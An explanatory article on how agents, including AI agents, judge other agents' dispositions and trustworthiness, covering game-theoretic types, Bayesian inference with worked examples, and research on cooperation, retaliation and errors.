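# How agents judge the dispositions and trustworthiness of other agents, and what happens when they judge wrongly

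## What is there to know about another agent?

Economists and computer scientists use "agent" to mean anything that chooses actions to achieve its aims, such as a person, a company, a state, or an AI system that negotiates a price. Agents often depend on one another. A buyer who pays in advance depends on the seller to ship the goods, and a programmer who merges a colleague's code depends on the colleague to have tested it. An agent needs some view of what the other is like before it can know what the other will do. An agent that thinks too well of others risks being exploited, and one that thinks too badly of them loses partners and may start fights.

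Psychologists and economists have mostly studied this problem in people, but it now arises for software too. An AI agent is typically a large language model connected to tools, which plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect these agents to deal increasingly with counterparties from other organisations, some of them unknown. Few of the companies they consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents to one another yet, but consumers' own agents had begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. Some safeguards that people rely on are weak with AI agents, because an agent's identity can be short-lived and nobody can deter it with dismissal or a lawsuit. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers do not currently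 train language-model agents for strategic dealings with competing or adversarial agents.

### Acts and dispositions

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as returning favours or punishing betrayal. One borrower might repay only lenders who can sue, while another repays everybody. If all their past lenders could sue, their records will look the same. A lender who can't sue wants to know which kind of borrower he is dealing with, but he can't tell from those records.

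People do seem to have dispositions of this kind, though weaker ones than everyday talk about character suggests. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, analysed games that more than 7,000 people in four countries had played, many of them with money at stake. Among the Norwegians, those who gave more to a stranger also tended to pay more into a common pool (a correlation of 0.22). About four months later, people who had given nothing in either game cooperated at a rate of about 30%, against 50% for ordinary cooperators and 60% for those who had given everything. Some of the difference between people therefore lasts, but a correlation of 0.22 means that conduct in one game accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other, so a single act is weak evidence of how someone will behave in the next situation.

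For AI agents, the gap between act and disposition may be even wider. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, which grew out of a 2025 workshop, warns against inferring too much from cooperation in simple games. Language models at the time behaved differently when a scenario was reworded, even if the game stayed the same. They were also poor strategists, and an agent may cooperate only because it hasn't noticed that it would gain by cheating. The foundation therefore distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do), which are close to dispositions.

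### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is one agent's choice to accept a risk that depends on another agent's conduct. Trustworthiness is a fact about that other agent, namely how likely it is to do what the first relies on it to do, which takes both the will and the ability. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, make the same distinction, but they define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable and treat the risky act as its result.

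They also distinguish trust from cooperation. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. An outsider watching them would learn a lot about the manager's power but very little about the colleague. Trust is different from predictability, too. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, his employees can predict his reaction, so they don't tell him anything. Trustworthiness depends on the task, since a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.

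### Two games and the idea of a type

Game theorists study these situations with small models in which each player's payoff depends on what both do. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players either cooperates or defects. In the stag hunt, cooperating means hunting a stag, which two hunters can catch only if both go after it, while each can catch a hare alone.

| What the players do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
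|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 4 each |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 0 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | 0 for the cooperator, 3 for the defector |
| Both defect | 1 each | 3 each |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 points rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 points each, to mutual defection, which gives them 1 each. A purely selfish player in a single round has no use for knowledge of the other player, because it defects anyway. That knowledge becomes useful when the game repeats, since the other player's later moves may depend on the current one. Much then depends on whether the other player is a reciprocator or an exploiter. A reciprocator cooperates with those it believes cooperate and withholds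 cooperation from the rest. An exploiter takes the benefit of others' cooperation and does not return it when it can avoid doing so.

In a stag hunt, each hunter has to judge the other even if they play only one round. If the partner goes after the stag with probability *p*, joining in yields 4*p* on average, while hunting hare yields a certain 3. Joining is the better choice only when *p* is above three quarters. Two hunters who wish each other no harm and would both gladly join, but who each see only a 70% chance that the other will, will both settle for hares.

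In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi devised a way to model such uncertainty. A player's type consists of the hidden features that shape its choices. These are its aims and beliefs and, in much work on artificial agents, its strategy. In Harsanyi's model, each player's type is drawn at random, with probabilities known to all, and each player learns only its own type. A player can still assign a probability to each type its partner might be, say 60% reciprocator and 40% exploiter, and choose the action that does best on average. These starting probabilities are called its prior, and the revised probabilities it holds after seeing evidence are called its posterior.

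### Four traits worth knowing

A complete description of another agent would be endless. Four traits do most of the work of prediction.

Regard for others runs from altruism through selfishness to spite. A simple model has an agent maximise its own payoff plus *w* times the other's payoff, where *w* is positive for an altruist, zero for a selfish agent and negative for a spiteful one. The difference between selfishness and spite matters in a stag hunt. If its partner is certain to hunt the stag, a selfish hunter joins in, because 4 is more than 3. A hunter with a *w* of −0.3 values the shared stag at 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 and the hare, which leaves the partner with nothing, at 3, so it hunts the hare and gives up one point to deny its partner four. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, even a selfish agent defects, and an agent needs a *w* above two thirds before it prefers to cooperate with a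 cooperator in a single round. An observer who knows this trait can predict whether the other agent will help when it gets nothing in return, and whether it will do harm even when that lowers its own payoff.

Competence is what an agent is able to bring about. Whether an observer should welcome it depends on the agent's regard for others. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) found this in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, using artificial players whose competence and regard for others they could set separately. Players earned a point for every coin they picked up, but taking a coin of their partner's colour cost the partner two points. Some artificial players were set to value only their own score, and others to value their partner's as well. In half of them, the software also overrode half the moves on average. After playing with all four kinds, 101 people rated the considerate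 players as warmer and the players without overrides as more competent. They preferred both considerate players to both selfish ones, and of the two selfish players they preferred the less competent one.

An agent's honesty and promise-keeping determine whether its statements are useful as evidence and whether it will keep its commitments when breaking them would benefit it. These qualities are distinct from goodwill, since a company can honour every contract without caring about its customers. People seem to make this distinction too. In *Validating a brief measure of four facets of social evaluation*, Koch, Smith and colleagues asked participants how they would act towards others in several economic games. Seeing someone as honest best predicted taking their advice, seeing them as friendly best predicted relying on their loyalty, and seeing them as able best predicted investing in their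 performance on a puzzle. Participants stated only what they intended to do, often judging from a photograph, so the results show how people use their impressions but not whether those impressions were right.

Retaliatory tendency is how readily and how strongly an agent punishes a wrong, even when doing so leaves it worse off. It predicts how the agent will respond to a betrayal, or to an accident that looks like one. The evidence suggests that observers can't infer it from an agent's other traits, although many models assume that those who punish cheats are themselves cooperators. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in which free-riders punished as much as cooperators did. Reigstad and colleagues likewise found almost no link between punishing and most measures of cooperation, though only 243 people entered that comparison and punishing cost them nothing. In personality research,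 *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* similarly treats the tendency not to exploit others and the tendency to forgive them as separate traits.

People who punish also do so for different reasons. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) gave 2,010 people in Britain and the United States six games in which another player might take 20 pence from someone. The participant could then pay 10 pence to reduce that player's money, usually by 30 pence. The most common strategy was never to punish. Among those who did punish, the choices fitted a wish for equal payoffs better than a wish to change the thief's behaviour. Different motives can also be hard to tell apart from behaviour. Someone who punishes to deter and someone who punishes for revenge would make the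 same choices in five of the six games. They would differ only in the game where a computer had decided on the theft, because there was nobody to deter.

### Three ways of dividing them up

Social psychologists usually work with two dimensions, which Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, call warmth (perceived intentions) and competence (the ability to carry them out). In research they review, the two accounted for 82% of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behaviour. People judge warmth first and give it more weight. One mean act can destroy a reputation for warmth, because even bad people are nice when it suits them. But a reputation for competence survives a few blunders, because nobody performs well without the ability.

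Warmth in this sense covers both honesty and friendliness. When proponents of five rival models met to settle their differences, they agreed to split warmth into friendliness and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness (Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, *Navigating the Social World*).

Research on trust in organisations had already separated goodwill from honesty. Mayer and colleagues name three grounds for finding someone trustworthy: ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the truster in particular) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable). Their example is a capable manager who treats one favoured employee generously and everybody else badly. The employee has good reason to think the manager benevolent but also reason to doubt the manager's integrity, and may wonder how long the favour will last. A single score for warmth would hide this conflict.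 Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early on, when a newcomer can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the newcomer gains direct experience.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's list is much more detailed, with 27 properties in five clusters: motives, modelling of oneself and others, communication and commitments, norms, and strategy.

| Trait | Fiske and colleagues | Mayer and colleagues | Cooperative AI Foundation |
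|---|---|---|---|
| Regard for others | Warmth | Benevolence | Altruism; positional preferences, which include spite |
| Competence | Competence | Ability | Several skills, such as theory of mind and finding equilibria |
| Honesty and promise-keeping | Warmth | Integrity | Trustworthiness, credibility, deception |
| Retaliatory tendency | No separate place | No separate place | Nearest: third-party sanctioning, exploitability |

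Two of the foundation's entries describe the agent doing the judging. Trustworthiness assessment is its skill at telling whom to trust. Baseline assumptions are its prior about other agents' unknown properties. Mayer and colleagues describe a human counterpart to these assumptions, the propensity to trust, which is a stable trait that governs how far a person trusts someone they know nothing about yet. Both entries affect how the agent itself fares. For example, according to the foundation, how easily others can exploit an agent may depend heavily on its baseline assumptions.

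All three schemes leave out retaliation, which is a serious gap for an agent among strangers. The Cooperative AI Foundation does name vengefulness elsewhere, in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, and adds that a readiness to punish can support cooperation in one setting and feed conflict in another. A tendency to retaliate is also hard to observe in advance. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* distinguishes properties that an evaluator can observe in an agent on its own from those that appear only in its dealings with others. A tendency to retaliate belongs to the second group, because it stays hidden until someone wrongs the agent.

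### The two mistakes

An observer who must decide whether to rely on another agent can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The other agent is trustworthy | The other agent is exploitative or incapable |
|---|---|---|
| **The observer judges it trustworthy** | Justified trust | False trust |
| **The observer judges it hostile or incapable** | False suspicion | Justified caution |

False trust means treating an exploitative or incapable agent as trustworthy, and it leads to exploitation or failure. False suspicion means treating a trustworthy agent as hostile or incapable. The observer loses a good partner and can provoke a conflict neither side wanted. The table simplifies trustworthiness, which is a matter of degree and varies by task. An observer can also make the right decision for the wrong reason. For example, an observer that mistakes a clumsy but well-meaning agent for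 a malicious one avoids a loss by declining to deal with it, but may later treat it as an enemy.

Retaliatory tendency does not fit into the table, because an observer can misjudge it in both directions whether or not the other agent is trustworthy. Suppose a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma defects because it believes that its partner never strikes back. If the belief is correct, the player gets 5 points in every round. If the partner instead responds by defecting for good, the player gets 5 points once and 1 in each round after that. After two rounds it has 6 points, the same as it would have earned from steady cooperation, and it falls two points further behind in each later round. An agent that underestimates retaliation thus gets into quarrels it would otherwise have avoided. An agent that overestimates it may give in to threats that the other would never carry out, avoid a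 harmless partner, or strike first against an attack that was never coming.

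## How can a disposition be inferred from behaviour?

An observer can see what another agent does but has to work out why. In the most common method, which computer scientists call type-based inference, the observer considers several types the agent might be, works out how each would probably act, and compares these predictions with what the agent did. The better the prediction for a type matches the action, the more probable that type becomes relative to the others. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the new probabilities.

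### A worked example

Suppose Bob has helped Alice, and it is now her turn to help him or refuse. Bob considers three types of agent she could be. A selfish agent never helps, an altruist always helps, and a reciprocator helps those it believes to be helpful. Before seeing what she does, Bob assigns a probability of 0.25 to "selfish", 0.5 to "reciprocator" and 0.25 to "altruist". He also allows for action errors by assuming that each type does what it intends nine times in ten.

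Alice refuses. A selfish Alice would refuse with probability 0.9, but a reciprocator or an altruist would refuse a helpful partner only by mistake, with probability 0.1. Bob multiplies his prior for each type by the probability that this type would refuse, then divides each product by their sum, 0.3, so that the results add up to one. If he helps again and she refuses again, he repeats the calculation, using these results as his new priors.

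| | Selfish | Reciprocator | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Probability of refusing a helpful partner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prior times that probability | 0.225 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Posterior after one refusal | 0.750 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Posterior after two refusals | 0.964 | 0.024 | 0.012 |

If Alice had helped the first time, the probability of "selfish" would have dropped to 0.036, and "reciprocator" would have risen to 0.643 and "altruist" to 0.321. "Reciprocator" would still be twice as likely as "altruist", because both types help a helpful partner. To tell them apart, Bob has to see how she treats someone who refuses to help. If he refuses to help her and she helps him anyway, "altruist" rises to 0.81 and "reciprocator" falls to 0.18.

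Bob's next move depends on these numbers and on what he wants. Suppose that helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other agent 3, that Bob cares only about his own points, and that Alice will have one more turn. His help doesn't change what a selfish or an altruistic Alice does next, but it raises the chance that a reciprocator helps him from 0.1 to 0.9, an expected gain of 2.4 points. He therefore gains on average from helping if the probability that she is a reciprocator is above 1/2.4, or about 0.42. Bob helps at the start, when this probability is 0.5, and stops after one refusal, when it is 0.17. He also stops once he is fairly sure that she is an altruist, since she will help him anyway, so knowing Alice better leads him to exploit her.

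### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that makes the same kind of inference but has a different aim. Their Bayesian Reciprocator cares about each partner to the degree that it believes the partner is like itself. It chooses the action that maximises

*U* = own payoff + Σ (*B*ⱼ × payoff of agent *j*)

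where *B*ⱼ is the probability it currently gives to agent *j* being a Bayesian Reciprocator too, and the sum runs over all the other agents. In the simple model of regard for others, an agent puts a fixed weight *w* on another's payoff. Here the weight is a belief, so it moves with the evidence. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the agent helps whenever 3*B* is more than 1, that is, when *B* is above one third. It starts with a *B* of 0.5 for every stranger and spreads the rest of its prior evenly over the other types, so it begins by helping. As it grows surer of a partner, it will pay a higher price for the same benefit. It gives no special treatment to altruists. Once it recognises one, *B* is close to zero and it stops helping, as Bob did.

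After each act it sees, the agent updates its beliefs by the rule

new *B*(type) ∝ old *B*(type) × P(act, given the type, the game and the actor's own beliefs)

where ∝ means that the agent then rescales the results to add up to one. For each type, it works out which action would have been best in that game and gives that action a high probability, leaving a small remainder for errors.

The calculation is hard because it must account for the actor's own beliefs. If Alice keeps her money at the start, Bob should conclude that she is probably selfish. If she keeps it just after he has kept his, she may be a reciprocator who now thinks he is selfish. To interpret her act, he needs to know what she thinks of him, which depends on what she thinks he thinks of her, and so on indefinitely. Earlier models stopped after a few levels. According to Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, that made beliefs unstable,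 and the number of models to track grew exponentially.

Their solution relies on common knowledge, meaning what both agents saw and know they both saw. Bob works out what a neutral onlooker would conclude from only the events he and Alice both observed, and takes that as Alice's view. Alice does the same and gets the same answer, so neither has to model the other's model. When every interaction is private, or every one is public, the number of shared views grows in proportion to the number of agents. When different groups see different events, there can be as many as one view for every possible group of observers, or 1,024 for ten agents.

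To test the agent, the team wrote a program that produces a new game for every encounter, with different costs, benefits and numbers of options. Standard strategies for the prisoner's dilemma can't play these games because no option is labelled "cooperate". Populations of ten players, a mix of Bayesian Reciprocators, selfish agents and altruists, then evolved over many generations. In each generation, one player copied another's type and was more likely to copy a player with a higher payoff.

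Selfish agents came to dominate when each pair played fewer than three private games, but Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type when pairs played three or more. With nine games per pair, Bayesian Reciprocators beat selfish agents as long as fewer than 30% of actions were errors. In another setting, no two players met twice, but others could watch them. Cooperation survived there even when more than 20% of actions were errors, provided that enough encounters were public.

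Observation errors, where an observer records an action wrongly, did far more damage. In the same setting of single encounters, with every act public, selfish agents won once the rate of such errors reached 7.5%. These errors are more harmful because they make observers disagree without knowing it. If Alice refuses by accident, everybody sees the refusal and makes the same allowance for it. But if Carol alone mistakes Alice's gift for a refusal, her opinion of Alice differs from everyone else's, though she assumes they all agree. She may then refuse to help Alice and expect approval, when the others see a selfish act.

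The team also entered the Bayesian Reciprocator in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma against well-known fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. It became the most common strategy under nearly every combination of error rate, game length and payoffs. Cooperation among the fixed strategies broke down entirely once errors exceeded 10%, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still prevailed at error rates of 20% to 30%.

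It copes with errors better because its readiness to forgive depends on what it already knows. In the worked example, a refusal at the first meeting raises the probability that the other agent is selfish from 25% to 75%, but the same refusal after three helpful acts leaves it at 0.4%. Tit-for-tat would respond the same way both times.

These simulations gave the agent an important advantage that it would not have with a real stranger. Its prior covered every type in the tournament, so each rival's true type was always among the possibilities it considered.

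### When beliefs about types become correct

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) examines how much depends on that list. In the paper, a type is any program that reads the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each possible next action, so types can include agents that learn. The observer updates its beliefs as Bob does. It then looks ahead through the possible futures and picks the action with the best expected long-run payoff, taking into account what each action would reveal about the other agent.

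They extend a 1993 result by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer to prove that this observer's predictions become correct if the other agent keeps the same type throughout, that type is on the observer's list, and the observer gives every type on the list a prior above zero. However small a margin of error one chooses, the probability the observer assigns to any future course of play that can actually occur will eventually stay within that margin of the true probability. The theorem does not establish how long this takes.

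However, an observer can predict an agent correctly without knowing its type. In one of the paper's examples, the other agent cooperates as long as the observer does. If the observer defects, the other agent starts to defect permanently, with a probability of 0.1 if it is of one type and 0.5 if it is of the other. An observer that always cooperates predicts this agent perfectly but never learns its type. If an observer that starts with even odds defects once and the other agent immediately begins its permanent defection, the observer assigns the harsher type a probability of 0.5/0.6, or 83%. That probability then stays the same, because both types behave identically from that point on. The two types differ only in their tendency to retaliate, and an observer that defects to learn about this tendency risks permanently losing the other agent's cooperation.

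The standard method, which multiplies together the probabilities that a type assigns to each observed action, fails when agents change type. Suppose that one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the agent switches between them at random. The first type's probability falls to zero as soon as the agent plays B, and the second's as soon as it plays A, so the observer soon rules out both. Adding the probabilities instead solves this problem but gives worse results in other cases. If an agent always plays A and the alternative on the list plays A half the time, multiplication converges on the truth, while addition settles at two thirds for the true type and one third for the false one. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the additive rule works if, in the long run, the types on the list never choose the same action and never act at random. Real dispositions seldom differ this clearly.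 Reciprocators and altruists, for example, act alike towards anyone helpful.

Priors can have lasting effects even when the observer soon identifies the other player's type. Albrecht and colleagues had an observer play 78 different two-player games while considering ten candidate types for the other player, always including the true one, and compared ten ways of setting the prior. The observer often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within twenty. The choice of prior could still significantly affect its long-term payoffs, because different priors led to different opening moves, and the other player adapted to those moves, which changed the rest of the game. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced this effect and sometimes increased it.

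If the true type is missing from the list, the observer may become confident of something false. A posterior only measures how plausible a candidate is relative to the others, so it can be near one even when the candidate fits the behaviour badly. Suppose that Alice decides by tossing a coin, and that Bob, with his three types, helps her every time. After ten helpful acts and ten refusals, his beliefs are back where they started. With nine helpful acts and eleven refusals he would be 96% sure that she is selfish, and with eleven helpful acts and nine refusals he would be 99.6% sure that she isn't. A coin could easily produce any of these records, but each of Bob's types would produce an even split only about six times in a million. All three types are almost certainly wrong, but Bob can't tell this from his posteriors.

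A wrong list of hypotheses is sometimes harmless. In another of the paper's examples, an observer has to choose the same side as an agent that alternates left, right, left, right. Two bad hypotheses, each wrong about half the time, still let the observer succeed by the second move. But if its only hypothesis is that the agent alternates in the opposite order, it picks the wrong side every time. Albrecht and colleagues show that for errors in the list to do no harm, play must move from one situation to the next with the same probabilities as if the observer knew the true types. Software can check this condition, but only if the designer already knows the true types.

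The observer can test its hypothesis statistically during the interaction. It uses the hypothesis to simulate many records of the other agent's behaviour, scores how well each fits the hypothesis, and rejects the hypothesis if the real record scores unusually badly by comparison. It can then try new types or switch to a cautious plan that maximises the payoff it can guarantee whatever the other agent does. With such a test, Bob would soon find that Alice fits none of his three types.

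### Estimating aims, learning summaries and matching strategies

An observer can estimate another agent's utility function, the formula by which it values outcomes, instead of choosing between a few labels. Each choice the agent makes narrows the range of functions it could have. Someone who pays 1 point to give another 3, and expects nothing back, must put a weight *w* of at least one third on the other's payoff. If she then refuses to pay 2 points for the same gift, her *w* is no more than two thirds. Unlike a list of past moves, the estimate can be used to predict what the agent will do in games the observer has never seen it play.

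Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built agents that estimate a partner's disposition during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent keeps a set of guesses about its partner, each made up of four numbers: the partner's general leaning towards cooperation, how strongly it responds to the agent's moves, how consistently it chooses, and how much it values the agent's payoff. After every round, guesses that predicted the partner's move well gain weight. The estimated leaning became strongly positive against a cooperative partner and negative against a largely selfish one, and the uncertainty shrank in both cases.

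The method requires the observer to know how the other agent sees the payoffs, what it expects in return, and how it turns preferences into choices. A selfish person who expects a favour later may also give up 1 point so that someone else gets 3, and an observer who overlooks this will think she is generous. Agents with different aims can also behave almost identically in a particular game. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of purely spiteful agents defected together in 100% of rounds and pairs of selfish agents in 99.9%, so an observer could not tell spite from self-interest in that game but could in a stag hunt. Albarracin and colleagues also confirmed that multiplying all of an agent's concerns by the same number has the same effect as making its choices more consistent. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't tell whether an agent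 cares more strongly or chooses more consistently.

A neural network can learn to summarise agents without a list of types or a formula for utility. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential design with three parts. The first compressed an agent's past behaviour in a simple grid world into a short string of numbers, the second did the same for the current episode, and the third used both to predict what the agent would do next. Because the network had trained on many different agents, it could make useful predictions about a new one from a few observations. The approach needs a large and varied population to learn from and, like a list of types, it handles unfamiliar agents poorly, because it gives them summaries suited to the agents in training. The summaries are also hard for people to read, so even one that supports good predictions may not show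 whether the agent is honest.

Strategy classifiers compare an agent's record with a catalogue of known strategies. Many strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma depend only on the previous round, so each can be described by four numbers, which give the probability that it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of that round. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the following versions.

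| Strategy | After both cooperated | After it cooperated and its partner defected | After it defected and its partner cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For each strategy, a classifier looks up the probability of each recorded move given the rounds before it, then multiplies these probabilities together. This is Bob's calculation with a different list of candidates. An evaluator can score the transcript of a language model's play in the same way and report which strategy it most resembles.

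The table also shows that the method fails to separate five of the six strategies until someone defects, because all five open with cooperation and continue it after mutual cooperation. If the partner defects once, tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver all defect in reply. If the partner then returns to cooperation, win-stay, lose-shift keeps defecting while the other two cooperate. If the partner goes on defecting instead, tit-for-tat defects while the other two cooperate. An observer therefore needs to see both situations to tell all three apart, and it loses some cooperation if it has to create them itself. Because language models are sensitive to wording, a model labelled "tit-for-tat" under one description of the game may need a different label under another.

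Identifying an opponent's strategy can still be useful. *The Art of War* (2014) describes an "information player" that works out its opponent's strategy from past play and responds accordingly. In evolving populations, it could invade nearly all known strategies that depend only on the previous round, and information players learned to cooperate with one another.

### Does an agent need to infer anything?

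All these methods need a lot of computation, and bacteria cooperate without any of them. Morozov and Feigel, in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), argue that a much simpler ability can be enough. In the standard evolutionary model, each individual has a single probability of cooperating, whoever it meets. Morozov said in a Nautilus interview, *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), that such populations collapse into universal defection within about 500 generations. He and Feigel changed only that assumption, letting the probability depend on whom the individual meets. For example, an individual might cooperate with members of its own group and one other group but cheat members of a third. High levels of cooperation then emerged without kinship, reputation scores or any rule about returning favours.

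Cooperation did not emerge every time, and it did not always last. A chart from the study, reproduced in BFHU's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, shows two simulated populations over 2,000 generations. One reaches almost complete cooperation and stays there, while the other collapses into selfishness. Morozov told Nautilus that a new mutant eventually displaces a dominant group, and that a group whose members don't cooperate with one another collapses after taking over.

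The result shows that cooperation in a population doesn't always require its members to work out one another's aims, but it is less useful to a single agent that has to decide about a stranger today. In the model, evolution replaces the inference that Bob makes. Individuals respond to their opponents in various ways, those with bad responses leave fewer descendants, and after many generations the remaining responses suit the opponents present. An agent can't go through that process before its first deal with a new partner. The mechanism also requires individuals to recognise one another consistently over many encounters, which is difficult among software agents with short-lived identities. Morozov leaves deception to future research, including the case where individuals hide the features by which others recognise them.

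Other simulations suggest when inference helps. Two of the fixed strategies, Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift, also respond to each partner, but without modelling its aims. When games were long and errors rare, Forgiver sustained cooperation if players took turns, and win-stay lose-shift did so if they moved at the same time. The Bayesian Reciprocator extended cooperation to shorter games, higher error rates and smaller benefits, although it was not tested in populations like Morozov and Feigel's. Fixed rules also suit some settings much better than others. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well across diverse conditions.

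Albarracin and colleagues raise a different doubt, about whether knowing one's partner better leads to much more cooperation. Their agents give a weight of λ to the partner's payoff and 1 − λ to their own, so a λ of 0.4 corresponds to a *w* of two thirds. The team ran the agents with and without the ability to learn about their partners. When the partner was fixed and strongly considerate, learning helped most at a λ of 0.4, where it raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8%. At a λ of zero, learning did not increase cooperation, and pairs of selfish agents that learned about each other never settled into cooperation. The effect was much larger when both agents had the same moderate regard for each other. Learning then raised mutual cooperation from 28.5% to 53.0% at a λ of 0.4, and from 1.5% to 19.5% at 0.3. From 0.5 upwards, it made little difference.

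The way these agents choose explains much of this pattern. In most of the experiments, they consider only the current round. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is then 5λ − 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates. If λ is below 0.2, defecting is better whatever the partner does, and if λ is above 0.4, cooperating is. A forecast of the partner's move can change which choice is better only when λ is between these limits, though some randomness in the agents' choices blurs them. A higher *p* also makes defecting more attractive, which is the reverse of what one would expect from a reciprocator. These agents have no reason to reward good partners, so the experiments provide little evidence of what knowledge about a partner is worth to an agent that does.

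An agent's model of its partner mattered far more when the agent planned further ahead. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it considered only the current round. When it planned two rounds ahead, it could foresee that its partner would repay cooperation with cooperation, and it cooperated 95% of the time. Its average payoff rose from about 2.4 to 2.9 points a round. Planning further ahead changed little against fixed partners that hardly responded to the agent's moves.

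Learning also fails to protect these agents from exploitation, because nothing they learn can change their λ. An agent with a λ of 0.6 could identify a selfish partner that always defected, but it kept cooperating and ended up 4.99 points a round behind, almost the largest gap the game allows. The Bayesian Reciprocator can reduce the weight it gives to an exploiter's payoff, because that weight is its belief about the partner. In the worked example, it helps only if its belief is above one third, and a single refusal would be enough to make it stop.

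## How can an agent tell ill will from accident, inability or fair punishment?

When Alice fails to help Bob, she may be selfish, she may have meant to help but made a mistake, she may have been unable to help, or she may be punishing him for an earlier refusal. Bob should respond differently in each case. Withdrawing his help makes sense against a selfish partner, but it can drive away one who made a mistake, and it won't make an incapable partner able to help. Because Alice's failure to help looks the same in every case, Bob has to consider the circumstances.

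### Fair punishment

Suppose Bob refused to help last time, and Alice, who saw this and now considers him an unhelpful partner, refuses to help him. Bob starts from the same priors as in the earlier example and again assumes that each type does what it intends nine times in ten. A selfish Alice would still refuse with probability 0.9, but now a reciprocator would too.

| | Selfish | Reciprocator | Altruist |
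|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Probability of refusing a partner who has just refused | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Posterior after the refusal | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| For comparison: posterior after refusing a helpful partner | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

After Alice refuses, "reciprocator" becomes the most probable type, and it is still twice as likely as "selfish". Bob has learned only that she is probably not an altruist.

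The calculation depends on what Alice believes about Bob, which may be false. Suppose Bob meant to help last time but refused by mistake. Because he knows he is helpful, he may assume Alice also saw him as helpful when she refused him, and put the probability that she is selfish at 0.75. The correct figure is 0.32, because she may have been punishing him for his earlier refusal. Bob can also be too lenient. If Alice never found out about that refusal, she could not have been punishing him for it, and the correct figure is 0.75.

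Onlookers have the same difficulty. If Carol sees Alice refuse to help Bob, Carol needs to know how Bob has behaved, and whether Alice knows it, to tell whether the refusal was fair punishment. The Bayesian Reciprocators built by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cooperate with players who have refused to help selfish ones. A simple count of how often Alice helps would lower her standing even if she refused because Bob was selfish.

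### Accidents

Even if Alice had no reason to punish Bob, she may have defected by mistake. A mistake is more likely the better Bob already thought of her. Suppose one intended move in eight comes out as its opposite. If Bob was 90% sure that Alice would try to cooperate, a defection has a 56% chance of being an accident. If he was only 50% sure, the chance is 12.5%.

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, measured how much uncertainty about a partner's intentions reduces cooperation. In their experiment, 338 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner either 3 or 8. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8. In some games the computer reversed one move in eight, and players saw only the move it carried out. In others it reversed moves at the same rate, but players also saw the move their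 partner had chosen. A third group of games had no errors.

When players could see intentions, they cooperated about as much as players in games without errors, and significantly more than those who saw only outcomes. More than two thirds of them used strategies that didn't depend on outcomes. Players who couldn't see intentions more often used strategies that took several past rounds into account, which Rand and colleagues interpret as an attempt to work out what the partner had meant to do. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by departing alone. In the game with the smaller benefit, permanent defection is the only equilibrium when intentions are hidden, but cooperation is also an equilibrium when they are visible.

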